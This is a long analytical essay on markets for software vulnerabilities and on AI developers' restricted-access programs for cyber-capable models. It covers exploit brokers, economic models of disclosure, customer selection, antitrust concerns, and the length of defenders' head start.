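The police force had used the exploit on a site that shared child abuse material. Exodus's chief executive, Logan Brown, thought it was reckless to attack far more widely than necessary, and he stopped working with the force. In Motherboard's *CEO of Company Behind Tor Browser Exploit*, he admits that a seller's control over its customers is "kind of an honor system," whatever the contracts require.

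In a later case, leaving exploits out of a product did not keep it defensive. Exodus sold a feed of undisclosed flaws, without exploits, for up to $250,000 a year and marketed it mainly to defenders. Techdirt's *American Malware Purveyor That Did Nothing To Limit Misuse Now Horrified* quotes a Forbes report that India bought the feed. Brown believes that Indian officials or a contractor picked out a Windows flaw and wrote an exploit, which the attackers then used against organizations in Pakistan and China. Exodus stopped selling new research to India in April 2021 and helped Microsoft patch the flaws.

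Exodus still serves both sides. Carahsoft, which resells its products to government, refers to "defensive customers" and "offensive customers." Carahsoft's *Exodus Intelligence Solutions for the Public Sector* lists a package that includes at least 50 reports a year on exclusive zero-days, with exploits.

### Why a seller can gain when others are exposed

Kannan and Telang's *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (2005) uses a formal model of companies like iDefense to examine whether paying for flaws and selling early protection leaves software users better off than having no market.

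The model has a researcher who never misuses a flaw, a hacker, many software users, and a company that buys from the researcher and sells to the users. The company first sets a reward for the researcher and a subscription fee for users. The researcher and the hacker then decide how hard to search for the one flaw, and each user decides whether to subscribe. A few users would lose a great deal in an attack, and many would lose little.

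Let *a* be the researcher's chance of finding the flaw at some point during the software's life, and *b* the hacker's. The chances of the outcomes that matter are:

- The researcher finds it first: a(1 − b/2)
- The hacker finds it first: b(1 − a/2)
- The researcher finds it first and the hacker finds it later: ab/2

If the hacker finds the flaw first, he attacks every user. If the researcher finds it first, subscribers are safe, and the company decides how much danger the others are in. If the company handles the flaw responsibly, the hacker can attack non-subscribers only if he later finds it independently, which has probability ab/2. If the company leaks the flaw once its subscribers are safe, the hacker can attack non-subscribers whenever the researcher was first. That has probability a(1 − b/2), which is normally much higher.

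A user will pay up to the expected loss that a subscription prevents, so a leak makes the subscription worth more. The company's most profitable fee is

4/9 × (chance that a subscription prevents an attack) × (largest loss any user faces)

At that fee, exactly one third of users subscribe, whether or not the company leaks.

This example uses the values from Kannan and Telang's graphs and assumes that nobody finds the flaw by luck. Suppose the most exposed user would lose $100,000. A company that plans to leak pays a reward high enough to give the researcher a 56 percent chance of finding the flaw, and the hacker's chance is 30 percent. With the leak, a subscription would prevent an attack 48 percent of the time, and the best fee would be about $21,200. If the company paid the same reward but didn't leak, those figures would fall to 8 percent and about $3,700.

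The next table lets the company, the researcher and the hacker adjust to each arrangement. The costs include subscription fees.

| Who handles the flaw | Average cost per user |
|---|---|
| A public body that warns everyone but pays researchers nothing | $13,900 |
| A company that leaks | $19,000 |
| A company that does not leak | $12,900 |
| A public body that warns everyone and pays researchers | $8,300, or $10,800 with the cost of the rewards |

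Kannan and Telang modeled the unpaid public body on CERT, which relied on volunteers to report flaws. If nobody finds flaws by luck, the body receives no reports, and the result is the same as having no market. The leaking company does worse than having no market, even though its rewards cut the chance that the hacker finds the flaw first from 42 to 22 percent. Kannan and Telang find the same ranking for most parameter values in the model.

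A company that cannot leak is only slightly better than nothing. It can't charge much, so it offers researchers little, and their chance of finding the flaw is 11 percent. If enough people report flaws for free, the unpaid public body does better than the company. With these numbers, that happens once the researcher and the hacker each have more than about a 12 percent chance of finding the flaw without trying.

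The public body that pays researchers gets the benefit of rewards without shutting out the two thirds of users who wouldn't pay the fee. Rewards make the researcher more likely to find a flaw first and discourage the hacker from searching. But this body comes out best largely because Kannan and Telang assume that it aims to minimize total losses. A real agency could be slow or short of money, or have its own use for a secret flaw.

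### How well the model fits

The model's main weakness is that it leaves reputation out of the company's profits, so the company loses nothing by leaking. Kannan and Telang found no legal liability for leaking in 2005, but a company caught doing it would soon struggle to find researchers willing to sell to it. Kannan and Telang accept that a company may choose not to leak, and there is no sign that iDefense or the ZDI ever leaked flaws on purpose. The ZDI also encrypts its filters so that nobody can work backward from them to the flaw.

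They also assume there is only one company. They expected a single large buyer to dominate because it could spread the cost of each flaw over more subscribers. Instead, nearly a dozen companies, including Facebook, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft, later began paying for flaws in their own software, eWeek reports. A bounty paid by the software's maker works somewhat like the model's paid public body, since everyone gets the patch without paying for a subscription.

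The model leaves out governments that want to buy the flaw for an attack, so the reward never has to compete with offers like Zerodium's. Vupen could leave other people exposed just by keeping quiet about flaws, and its government customers paid it to do so. Laws against leaking would not have changed that.

A later proposal resembled the paid public body. In *International Vulnerability Purchase Program* (2013), NSS Labs, the testing company that later sued CrowdStrike, argued that governments could afford to buy flaws on a large scale because the cost would be small next to the losses from cybercrime. Such a program would probably push up prices, since sellers would know that a rich buyer wanted everything. It would work best for flaws that cost little to find, which AI is making more common.

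### How long a secret flaw lasts

Keeping a flaw secret does less harm if nobody else is likely to find it. The best-known evidence on how likely that is comes from the research organization RAND, whose *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016. The study did not name the supplier of its data, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

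The flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* reports that a quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Nothing about a flaw indicated whether it would last. In a typical year, somebody else found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws, and the chance of this happening in the first 90 days was below 1 percent.

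These numbers support keeping flaws secret. An agency that reported a flaw would give up a useful tool, and the public would gain protection from a flaw that probably no one else would disclose soon. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, while the greater worry is that a rival spy agency finds the same flaw and keeps it. Ablon also warned that the results apply only to similar collections of flaws.

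Independent discovery of the same flaw was already becoming more common before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. DeSombre Bernsen (2025) concluded in *Crash exploit and burn*, a report for the Atlantic Council, that governments can almost never be sure an exploit is theirs alone, partly because of this trend.

AI should further increase the rates at which separate people find the same flaw. Two people who run the same model on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws. Different models also find some, but not all, of the same flaws, as Fort's tests on FreeBSD code showed.

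Nobody can derive a new yearly rate from such tests, but a hypothetical one shows why the rate matters. If others found half of all secret flaws each year, at a steady pace, they would find about 16 percent within 90 days. Even the ZDI's 120-day deadline might then give software makers too much time. If an agency held a flaw for years, someone else would very likely find it too.

The software makers' side of the market is struggling with the number of reports, because anybody can generate a plausible one and checking whether it is true takes more work. By April 24, 2026, the ZDI had received 490 percent more submissions that month than in April 2025, according to Mashable's *AI has led to a zero-day bug discovery crisis* (2026). Submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms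 battle rise in AI-slop reports* adds that the data-transfer tool Curl suspended its paid bounties in January and the software company Nextcloud paused its own in April.

### From selling flaws to selling the means of finding them

An exploit loses value when defenders learn about the flaw it uses. Once Exodus had told Fortinet how to detect attacks using the exploit, it was worth less to the police, and once Mozilla had patched Firefox, it was worth little to anyone. A company that sold to both sides therefore had some reason to choose one.

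An AI developer sells the ability to find flaws, which is much harder to exhaust. It can help a bank clean up its own code and help an agency search phone software, and neither sale makes the other less valuable. The two customers conflict only when they search the same code. Defenders can use up part of the supply of flaws, as Mozilla did when it used Mythos on Firefox, but programmers keep writing new code, and a stronger model may find flaws the last one missed.

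The ZDI's method carries over best to output-only products. Like a ZDI filter, Claude Security gives customers some protection without giving them the tool behind it, but unlike the filter, it reveals the flaw. Project Glasswing gave its members more than the ZDI gives its subscribers. A member that used Mythos to search open-source software could learn of a flaw in a program that thousands of other organizations also ran, and those organizations had to rely on that member to report it.

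Customers in the less restricted tiers, such as Anthropic's Red Team Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Red, resemble those of Exodus in that the seller has to trust what they say about their intentions. But Exodus could not see what India did with its feed, while an AI developer can monitor requests and cut off a customer partway through an attack. Monitoring is better than trust alone, though it is weaker when a customer is exempt from data retention, and it does nothing about flaws the customer has already found.

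Vupen's model has no direct equivalent among AI developers. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI withholds flaws from software makers so that agencies can use them. But an agency with access to a model could find flaws itself and tell nobody. The developer would then earn money from those flaws without having to hide anything, and might not even know they existed.

Kannan and Telang's argument also changes when the product is a model. A developer can make its subscribers' protection more valuable without leaking a flaw, because releasing a capable model to the public can expose non-subscribers to more attacks. But the release also gives non-subscribers a tool for defending themselves, while a leaked flaw gives them almost nothing. How closely the developer's incentive resembles the leaking company's depends on how much of the model's ability the public can use for defense.

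### A developer's own stock of flaws

Anthropic has said that Mythos found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to *AI bug bounty in 2026* (2026). Until the software makers patch them, Anthropic knows of weaknesses in software that almost everybody uses. Any developer that tests a strong model on real code will build up knowledge of unpatched flaws, even if it reports everything promptly, because the model finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Records of the flaws its customers have found add to that knowledge.

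If a developer held 1,000 undisclosed flaws for a year, other people would find and disclose about 57 of them at RAND's rate, and AI has probably raised that number. The rest would still be worth stealing. ForkLog reports that in 2026 the US government sanctioned the exploit broker Operation Zero over eight exploits stolen from an American defense contractor. A developer's stock could be more than a hundred times as large, although a thief would need to do more work on any flaw that lacked a finished exploit.

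The stock could also tempt the developer itself. If its security product warned paying customers about flaws in shared software before the makers had fixed them, each month of delay would make the product more valuable. TrendAI has had this incentive for years. A developer could easily copy TrendAI's deadline and public list of pending cases. One with thousands of flaws could also publish how many it has found, how many it has reported and how old the unreported ones are. Outsiders could not confirm the count of unreported flaws from the list alone. An auditor would have to compare the count with the developer's own records of what its models found.

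## How developers choose customers and compete with them

Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Axios argues that they now also compete on access to models, which makes Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers." Some vendors already advertise that access. Elisity, which sells software that splits a network into small isolated zones, says it is the first vendor of its kind to announce a place in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

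A developer has this power over applicants only if it can choose among them. If it admitted everyone who met a published standard, and outsiders could check the results, applicants would have little reason to lobby it. But Axios reported that organizations spent about two months in the spring of 2026 lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

### What the developers look for

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members mainly for how widely their software is used and how well they could keep the model secure, since an attacker who takes over a member's account may gain access to the model. For later expansions, Anthropic promised priority to essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers.

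Outsiders can't check how Anthropic applied these criteria. Its estimate of more than 100 million people at risk covered only "most" of the June members, so Anthropic must have admitted some on other grounds. It also declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Justin Beals, who runs a security startup, told SiliconANGLE that "opacity is not a security strategy" and that organizations with access become valuable targets. The risk of being targeted is also a reason to withhold their names, although Anthropic had named its launch partners.

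OpenAI describes a more open approach in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), promising "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks and rejecting the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." But an identity check doesn't show what applicants will do with the model. Someone also had to choose the limited group of vetted vendors, organizations and researchers to whom OpenAI first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time.

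### Interests that could bend the choice

At least six of Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners had a financial stake in Anthropic, directly or through an affiliate. The Decoder reports that by March 2025 Google had committed $3 billion and Amazon $8 billion, on terms that require Anthropic to train and run its models on their platforms. Anthropic (2025) named Cisco's investment arm as an investor that month. In February 2026, eight weeks before the launch, Anthropic (2026) listed JPMorganChase, Microsoft and NVIDIA as investors.

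Some of the Glasswing members added in June had similar ties to Anthropic. On May 28, Anthropic (2026) announced that the chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix had joined its latest funding round as strategic partners. Five days later, the press named both among the new Glasswing members.

These ties are probably less serious than they look. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run much of the world's computing, and NVIDIA and Cisco products are used almost everywhere, so a neutral body choosing companies by reach would have picked most of the same ones. Anthropic also chose Apple, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, none of which is among the investors it named in these rounds.

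JPMorganChase is a harder case because it was an investor and the only bank among the named launch partners, though several other large banks could claim similar reach. Some other American banks may have been among the more than 40 members Anthropic didn't name, since Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026) refers to "some U.S. banks" with access in late April. We can't tell whether investors got special treatment without comparing them with similar applicants that had no stake, and only Anthropic has the full list of applicants.

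Large accounts create the same difficulty. In February, more than 500 customers were each spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic, and eight of the ten largest US companies were customers. Turning one of them away risks far more revenue than turning away a small firm. But very large companies often run software that many people depend on, so they would also rank high if a developer chose customers by reach alone.

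Developers also have an interest in publicity, because a program that includes famous companies and governments helps to sell shares. Anthropic announced the June expansion one day after revealing that it had confidentially filed for a possible stock market listing, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026). The timing is weak evidence that publicity motivated the expansion, though, because Anthropic had been preparing it with its partners for weeks.

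Anthropic also had a reason to please Washington, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that the White House was preparing a way for federal agencies to use Mythos despite that designation, while trying to limit its spread among civilians. A developer that needs a government's goodwill has an incentive to choose customers the government likes.

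### Who got in and who waited

Madhavi Singh, in an article for the competition policy site ProMarket, points out that the April launch left out OpenAI, Meta and Oracle, and that nobody outside Anthropic knew how it had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure. She adds that the launch included CrowdStrike but not smaller security firms.

Within ten days, Indian payment companies including One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs were asking Anthropic for access to Mythos so they could look for flaws in their own systems (Bloomberg, *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos*, 2026). On April 21, Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said in a speech that all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). A week later,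 his colleague Michael Theurer, who supervises banks, urged the EU to seek access for European banks.

The trade blog Tech Jacks Solutions argued that restricting Mythos shut out most of the people best able to judge whether it was dangerous enough to restrict. AISI's tests partly addressed this objection, but AISI is one government body, and independent researchers still couldn't repeat its work.

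Many of those who had been waiting gained access in the June expansion. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* lists Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy, India and Japan among those that would get access. The new members included the payments network Swift, the clearing company Euroclear, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, and Okta, a vendor that manages logins. South Korea's internet security agency also gained access, according to Stockopedia's *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*.

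SK Telecom, one of the Korean companies, had stepped back from an earlier attempt to join Anthropic's Glasswing consortium. Ko (2026), in *SK Telecom Moves to Join Anthropic's 'Glasswing' Security Consortium*, calls the company a strategic investor in Anthropic and reports that South Korea's entry into OpenAI's program seems to have revived its bid. A developer has less power over which companies gain an advantage when those companies can turn to a rival developer.

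Smaller vendors got access later, and it was more limited. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that ArmorCode, a security company, joined Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program in August. The program did not include Mythos then. Small testing firms have been able to apply for Mythos since October, but independent researchers can get only the lowest tier, whatever their record. A researcher who writes exploits to prove that flaws are real therefore has to join or start a company, or use another developer's model.

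### Reasons to keep the group small

Anthropic's main explanation was that nobody had safeguards good enough for a general release. Until such safeguards existed, the company had to rely on choosing trustworthy users, and checking users takes time.

On the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Each member added to Glasswing increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of letting the model leak, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 22 percent with 50 members and 63 percent with 200. If the 150 newcomers each have only a 0.1 percent chance, the risk with 200 members falls to 33 percent.

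This arithmetic is a stronger argument for strict security requirements than for a small group. It also favors large companies, which can afford good security staff, although they have more employees who could misuse an account. Anthropic's current limits of 75 and 25 users in the upper tiers address that problem.

Computing power was probably a limit as well. Anthropic didn't give this as a reason in its April or June announcement, but when it raised $65 billion in May, it said it needed more capacity to meet demand. It had recently signed agreements for more capacity with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX. A shortage could explain why Anthropic admitted 50 organizations rather than 5,000, but not why it chose those 50. A company short of capacity also has more reason to save it for its best customers.

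### Whether developers displace security vendors

CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco joined Glasswing less than seven weeks after Anthropic released its own security product, Claude Code Security. The preview, launched on February 20, scanned a company's code for flaws and suggested patches. Investors reacted immediately. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that CrowdStrike's shares fell 8 percent, Okta's 9.2 percent and those of JFrog, which manages and checks software packages, 25 percent. A fund that tracks the security industry dropped 4.9 percent in one day, to its lowest level since November 2023.

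Security companies' shares fell again in March, after Anthropic accidentally published a draft post about Mythos. Fortune (2026) lists seven that lost between 5 and 11 percent, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which became Anthropic's launch partners within weeks.

The largest vendors recovered quickly. By May 22, CrowdStrike was worth $168 billion and Palo Alto Networks $211 billion, both at or near record highs. In February, the bank Berenberg had argued that Claude Code Security competed in a field worth only about 1.2 percent of the security market. Most of what the big vendors sell, such as monitoring a company's computers for break-ins, was outside that field.

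These prices are poor evidence about the companies with the most to lose, those that mainly sell code scanners. Anthropic's scanner, since renamed Claude Security, helped customers patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, CyberScoop reports. In April, OpenAI said its Codex Security had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes of critical and high-severity flaws. Some customers may run these products alongside an older scanner, so the numbers don't show how much business other vendors have lost.

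The evidence that developers supply vendors is better. In May, OpenAI named Cisco, SentinelOne, Snyk, Semgrep and Socket among its security partners. Snyk, Semgrep and Socket help programmers catch unsafe code, and they buy from OpenAI while competing with its Codex Security. Palo Alto Networks used Mythos on its own products and found seven times as many flaws as in a usual month.

AI also gives vendors new products to sell. In May, Wiz, Cyera and Datadog released tools that let companies monitor how their staff use Claude. Resilient Cyber thinks vendors won't lose this business to the developers for now, because a bank or hospital won't accept a developer's assurance that it polices itself. But it warns that a developer could later choose to compete with its partners.

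So far, Anthropic and OpenAI seem to supply much of the industry and compete with a small part of it. For a company they compete with, the main supplier of its most important input may also be its main rival.

### Foreclosure in three steps

Foreclosure means weakening a competitor by denying it something it needs or giving it worse access. In certain mergers, the European Commission checks for foreclosure by asking whether a company could shut rivals out, whether it has an incentive to, and whether competition would suffer (PYMNTS). The same questions can be asked about a developer that has built its own security product without a merger.

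**Ability.** A vendor whose code scanner runs on Claude Opus might want to upgrade to Mythos. When Claude Security moved to Mythos 5 on August 21, Anthropic described the model as "coming soon" to partners' tools. A vendor that wasn't one of those partners could not apply for access until some time after October 6. Anthropic now aims to decide on such applications in about a week, so the vendor would have been more than seven weeks behind Claude Security, even if it needed almost no time to build its product.

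Anthropic was able to impose that delay, but whether it hurt the vendor depends on what else the vendor could buy. OpenAI was also supplying security companies, so the vendor could have switched, but it would have had to go through another vetting process and rebuild its product around another model.

**Incentive.** Anthropic also earns money from each customer the vendor serves with Mythos, because the vendor pays for the model. Suppose Anthropic makes $10,000 a year in profit on each one, but would make $15,000 if the customer moved to Claude Security, because the customer would buy other Anthropic services too.

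| What Anthropic does | Profit from a customer who stays with the vendor | Profit from a customer who switches |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the vendor at once | $10,000 | No reason to switch |
| Supplies it seven weeks late | About $8,650 | $15,000 |
| Never supplies it | $0 | $15,000 |

Refusing to supply the vendor is profitable in the first year only if more than two thirds of the vendor's customers switch. A seven-week delay is profitable if about 21 percent do, and it costs the developer even less if the vendor keeps buying Opus while it waits. We should therefore worry more about developers always giving the vendor new models a little late than about them refusing to supply it.

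These figures are invented, and the extra $5,000 may be too high, since Anthropic adds no fee for Claude Security scans. If Anthropic made the same profit on a customer either way, neither a refusal nor a delay would ever increase its profit. Anthropic would also lose the full $10,000 if a vendor responded to a delay by moving permanently to OpenAI. The incentive would be stronger if Anthropic planned to charge more for Claude Security later, once it had fewer competitors.

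Seven weeks is a short time for a company to replace its security vendor, and no evidence has emerged that the delay drove any vendor out of business. Some buyers also benefited by getting Mythos scans in August, sooner than they otherwise would have. The harm would be greater if this happened with every new model, because a vendor that is always one model behind will struggle to sell a scanner, even if the rest of its product is better.

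Anthropic's safety reason is plausible, because it knew what Claude Security would let a user do, whereas it had to check each partner's product separately. But it could have offered vendors the same restricted scan on the same day, as a service they could build into their own products without direct access to the model. The safety explanation for August will look more plausible if Anthropic launches its next scanner that way, and less so if vendors have to wait again.

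### What the law requires

A vendor in this position would get little help from US antitrust law, because even a monopolist may generally choose whom it deals with. The Network Law Review describes two possible exceptions, but the Supreme Court is very skeptical of one of them, the idea that a company must share an "essential facility."

The other exception comes from the *Aspen Skiing* case of 1985, in which a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. A vendor that Anthropic had supplied for years and then cut off to promote Claude Security could try to use this exception, but a vendor that had never had Mythos would have a much weaker case. Either would first have to show that Anthropic had monopoly power.

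Lawyers and economists disagree about whether this is too lenient. According to *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022), supporters of a duty to deal want to stop dominant companies from using control of a critical input to eliminate competition. Opponents think companies will invest less in new technology if they have to share it. The opponents' argument is weaker for a model that its developer already sells to many other customers, since the developer would still be paid. But a judge who ordered Anthropic to supply a vendor would also have to decide whether that vendor could be trusted with a dangerous model, which courts are poorly equipped to judge.

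EU law is stricter with dominant companies. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that opposes this approach, says the EU has repeatedly made companies share their property with less successful rivals. But the traditional test is still hard to meet. Under the 1998 *Bronner* judgment, a dominant company's refusal to supply a rival is unlawful only if the product is indispensable, the refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the rival, and the company has no objective justification.

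A 2025 judgment about Google's Android Auto, a system for using phone apps in cars, made it easier to bring such a case. The EU's highest court held that the product need not be indispensable if the dominant company developed it for other businesses to use as well. Claude seems to meet that condition, since Anthropic sells it to security vendors as a base for their products. But the court also accepted that a company may refuse access that would endanger the security of its platform. Anthropic would surely rely on that exception, and would have to prove that access posed such a danger.

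In both the US and the EU, the vendor's biggest problem would be that the developers compete with each other. A court is unlikely to find that Anthropic dominates a market in which OpenAI sells a comparable model. When OpenAI launched its first access program in February, it predicted that many providers would soon offer models, including open ones, with strong hacking skills, and by May this was partly true.

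Competition between developers gives security vendors limited protection. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell scanners, so a vendor that leaves one for the other is still buying from a rival. If both developers gave their own products a head start of a few weeks, each could truthfully point to the other as an alternative, but the vendor would be late with either one. Neither developer would need to be dominant or to coordinate with the other for this to happen. A vendor could avoid both by using an open model, but it would then be working several months behind them.

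### Competitors inside one program

Glasswing also raises an antitrust question because its members agreed to share information and best practices where they could, and some of them are competitors. Google competes with Anthropic in AI models, and CrowdStrike competes with Palo Alto Networks in security. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, which can include jointly boycotting other companies.

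Singh argues that Glasswing "clearly constitutes a concerted action" and risks breaking this law. In her view, members could secure their products while smaller rivals remained exposed, and the practices they agreed on could become standards that newcomers would struggle to meet. She also notes that the Justice Department has treated some information exchanges as violations even when no price-fixing followed.

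A group boycott requires competitors to agree to exclude somebody, and there is no public evidence that Glasswing's members had any say in whom Anthropic admitted. If Anthropic chose alone, its choices fall under the lenient rules on refusing to deal. The boycott argument would be much stronger if a document showed, for example, that one security vendor had asked Anthropic to keep out another.

Singh's concern about information is harder to dismiss. Discussing flaws in shared software is useful and has little to do with prices, but members could also discuss product plans at the same meetings, and outsiders wouldn't know. At first, outsiders couldn't learn much about the flaws either. Tech Brew relays a report that partners had asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later relaxed so that members could share findings with other companies and the public. That change reduced the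 advantage of membership and is what we would expect from a program meant to protect everyone.

Singh proposes that companies in such a program ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department issued several quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could work together. A letter could limit what the companies share, how long they have exclusive access, and whether they may use the model to improve the products they sell. It wouldn't rule out a later lawsuit, but it would make one much less likely.

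Companies had little other official guidance when Glasswing began. The US agencies had withdrawn the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they issued in 2000, partly because the guidelines didn't cover technologies such as AI, as ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recounts. In May 2026, the agencies were still working on a replacement.

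## How long defenders get a head start, and what it achieved

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. How long such a head start should last depends on how fast defenders and attackers work, but its actual length also depends on what the developer earns or loses by waiting and when its rivals catch up.

### A model of the race

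In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) analyze the release of a new AI model as a game. The developer moves first by choosing a window, the number of weeks in which defenders have the new model while attackers still have the previous one. A window of zero is a public release. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides.

Defenders and attackers then race over the same vulnerabilities, and each side can attempt one step a week. Attackers must find a flaw and write an exploit, after which they can do damage every week. Defenders must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. Releasing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

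Any attempt at finding, writing or testing may fail, and a better AI model makes success more likely. Nobody has measured the weekly success rates, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the rates from benchmark results. The simulated panel estimated that attackers with Mythos Preview had a 31 percent chance per week of finding a flaw and a 26 percent chance of turning it into an exploit. For attackers with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates were 22 and 14 percent.

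A step with a 25 percent chance of success takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps in this way gives the average time each side needs for one flaw:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attackers have an exploit after | Defenders release a patch after | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attackers, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attackers, by 3.1 weeks |
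| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defenders, by 1.5 weeks |

A better model for everyone speeds up both sides but doubles the attackers' lead. Giving it only to defenders puts them in front. Defenders therefore benefit from the gap between the two sides' capabilities, and gain little when both improve together. In the full game, moving both sides from the much older GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34. Defenders' welfare hardly changed, going from −13.79 to −13.22. (One unit of welfare is the damage attackers do in a week by exploiting one flaw that nobody has patched.)

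The gap still matters after a patch is released. Attackers would need about 3.4 weeks on average to turn a patch into an exploit with Mythos Preview, and 5.9 weeks with Opus 4.6. Landolt and colleagues assume that one ninth of users install the patch each week, so 38 percent of users would be protected by the time an exploit made with Mythos Preview is ready, compared with 65 percent for Opus 4.6.

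For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the developer's best choice is to give defenders a 24-week head start. Compared with a public release, this raises defenders' welfare by 3.48 and cuts the attack frequency by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27.

The case for giving defenders some head start is fairly robust within the game. Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation 150 times for each of four model upgrades, varying the success rates within the panel's range of estimates. Some head start was best in 80 to 95 percent of runs, depending on the upgrade.

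The length of the head start is much less certain. With one flaw instead of two, the best window for Mythos Preview falls to 12 weeks, because defenders who can take only one step a week have half as much to do. One language model played all five "experts", so their disagreements probably understate the uncertainty. The assumption about installation also looks optimistic, because it is based on an average of 63 days for software companies to deal with a flaw, but in the game everyone has finished by day 63.

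### What the developer gains or loses by waiting

The developer in the game picks the window that gives it the highest payoff:

payoff = defenders' welfare − (cost of delay per week × weeks of delay)

There are no public data on how much a developer loses by delaying, so Landolt and colleagues assumed a loss of 0.05 per week, a value at which the decision is not trivial. With a 24-week window, the developer loses 1.2 and defenders gain 3.48. Another week would help defenders by less than 0.05, so the developer ends the window there.

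This formula already contains the conflict of interest, because the developer loses the sales while other people suffer the damage. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the developer may therefore choose a shorter window than is best for society. They also generously assume that the developer cares about defenders' losses as much as its own. A developer that cared half as much would act as if each week of delay cost 0.10.

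**Income from exclusivity** lengthens the window. A developer may be able to charge more for a model that few others can get, win customers who stay, or sell its shares at a higher price. If this brings in 0.03 a week, the net cost of delay falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and the developer waits longer. If it brings in more than 0.05, the developer gains by waiting and holds the model back for as long as it can, which in this game is 48 weeks. Defenders would gain little from the second half of that period, since keeping attackers a generation behind for all 48 weeks is worth 3.75 to defenders, only 0.27 more than the 24-week window.

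Moderate income from exclusive access could help by offsetting the lost sales that tempt a developer to release too early. A large income would lead the developer to withhold the model from everyone else long after members had got most of the benefit. Anthropic's exclusivity income from Glasswing was probably small at first, since Anthropic gave members up to $100 million in free credits, though this estimate excludes any effect on its share price.

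A rival about to release a comparable model usually shortens the window. If that release will put the model in attackers' hands in week 12, the last 12 weeks of a 24-week wait protect nobody and cost the developer 0.6. If the date is unknown but the chance of such a release is 5 percent each week, the head start has a 54 percent chance of lasting 12 weeks and a 29 percent chance of lasting 24. The later weeks are worth much less, so the developer should plan for fewer of them. Landolt and colleagues left competition between developers for future work.

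If the rival blocks dangerous requests or sells only to vetted customers, attackers still lack the capability and defenders keep their head start, but the first developer begins to lose customers. It then has a commercial reason to release, even though waiting is still safer. Anthropic was in roughly this position from late April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with blocks on writing exploits.

### How long the head start lasted

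| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| March | Launch partners already have Mythos Preview | Before launch |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing | 0 |
| April 23 | OpenAI announces GPT-5.5 | 16 |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations | 56 |
| Later in June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public, with dual-use security work blocked | 57 to 84 |
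| October 6 | Anthropic opens its three-tier program | 182 |

Most other defenders had to wait 182 days after the launch, until the three-tier program, before they could apply for a version with fewer blocks. That is close to the 168-day window that Landolt and colleagues calculated, but their window ends when attackers get the model. Neither Fable 5 nor the October program was meant to give attackers anything, so by the paper's definition Anthropic's window was still open in October.

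Other companies' models were more likely to end the head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. AISI estimates that open models trail by 4 to 7 months, so they would catch up with Mythos Preview between August and November. Open models were still well behind in early summer. Mosk reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model released in June, scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview.

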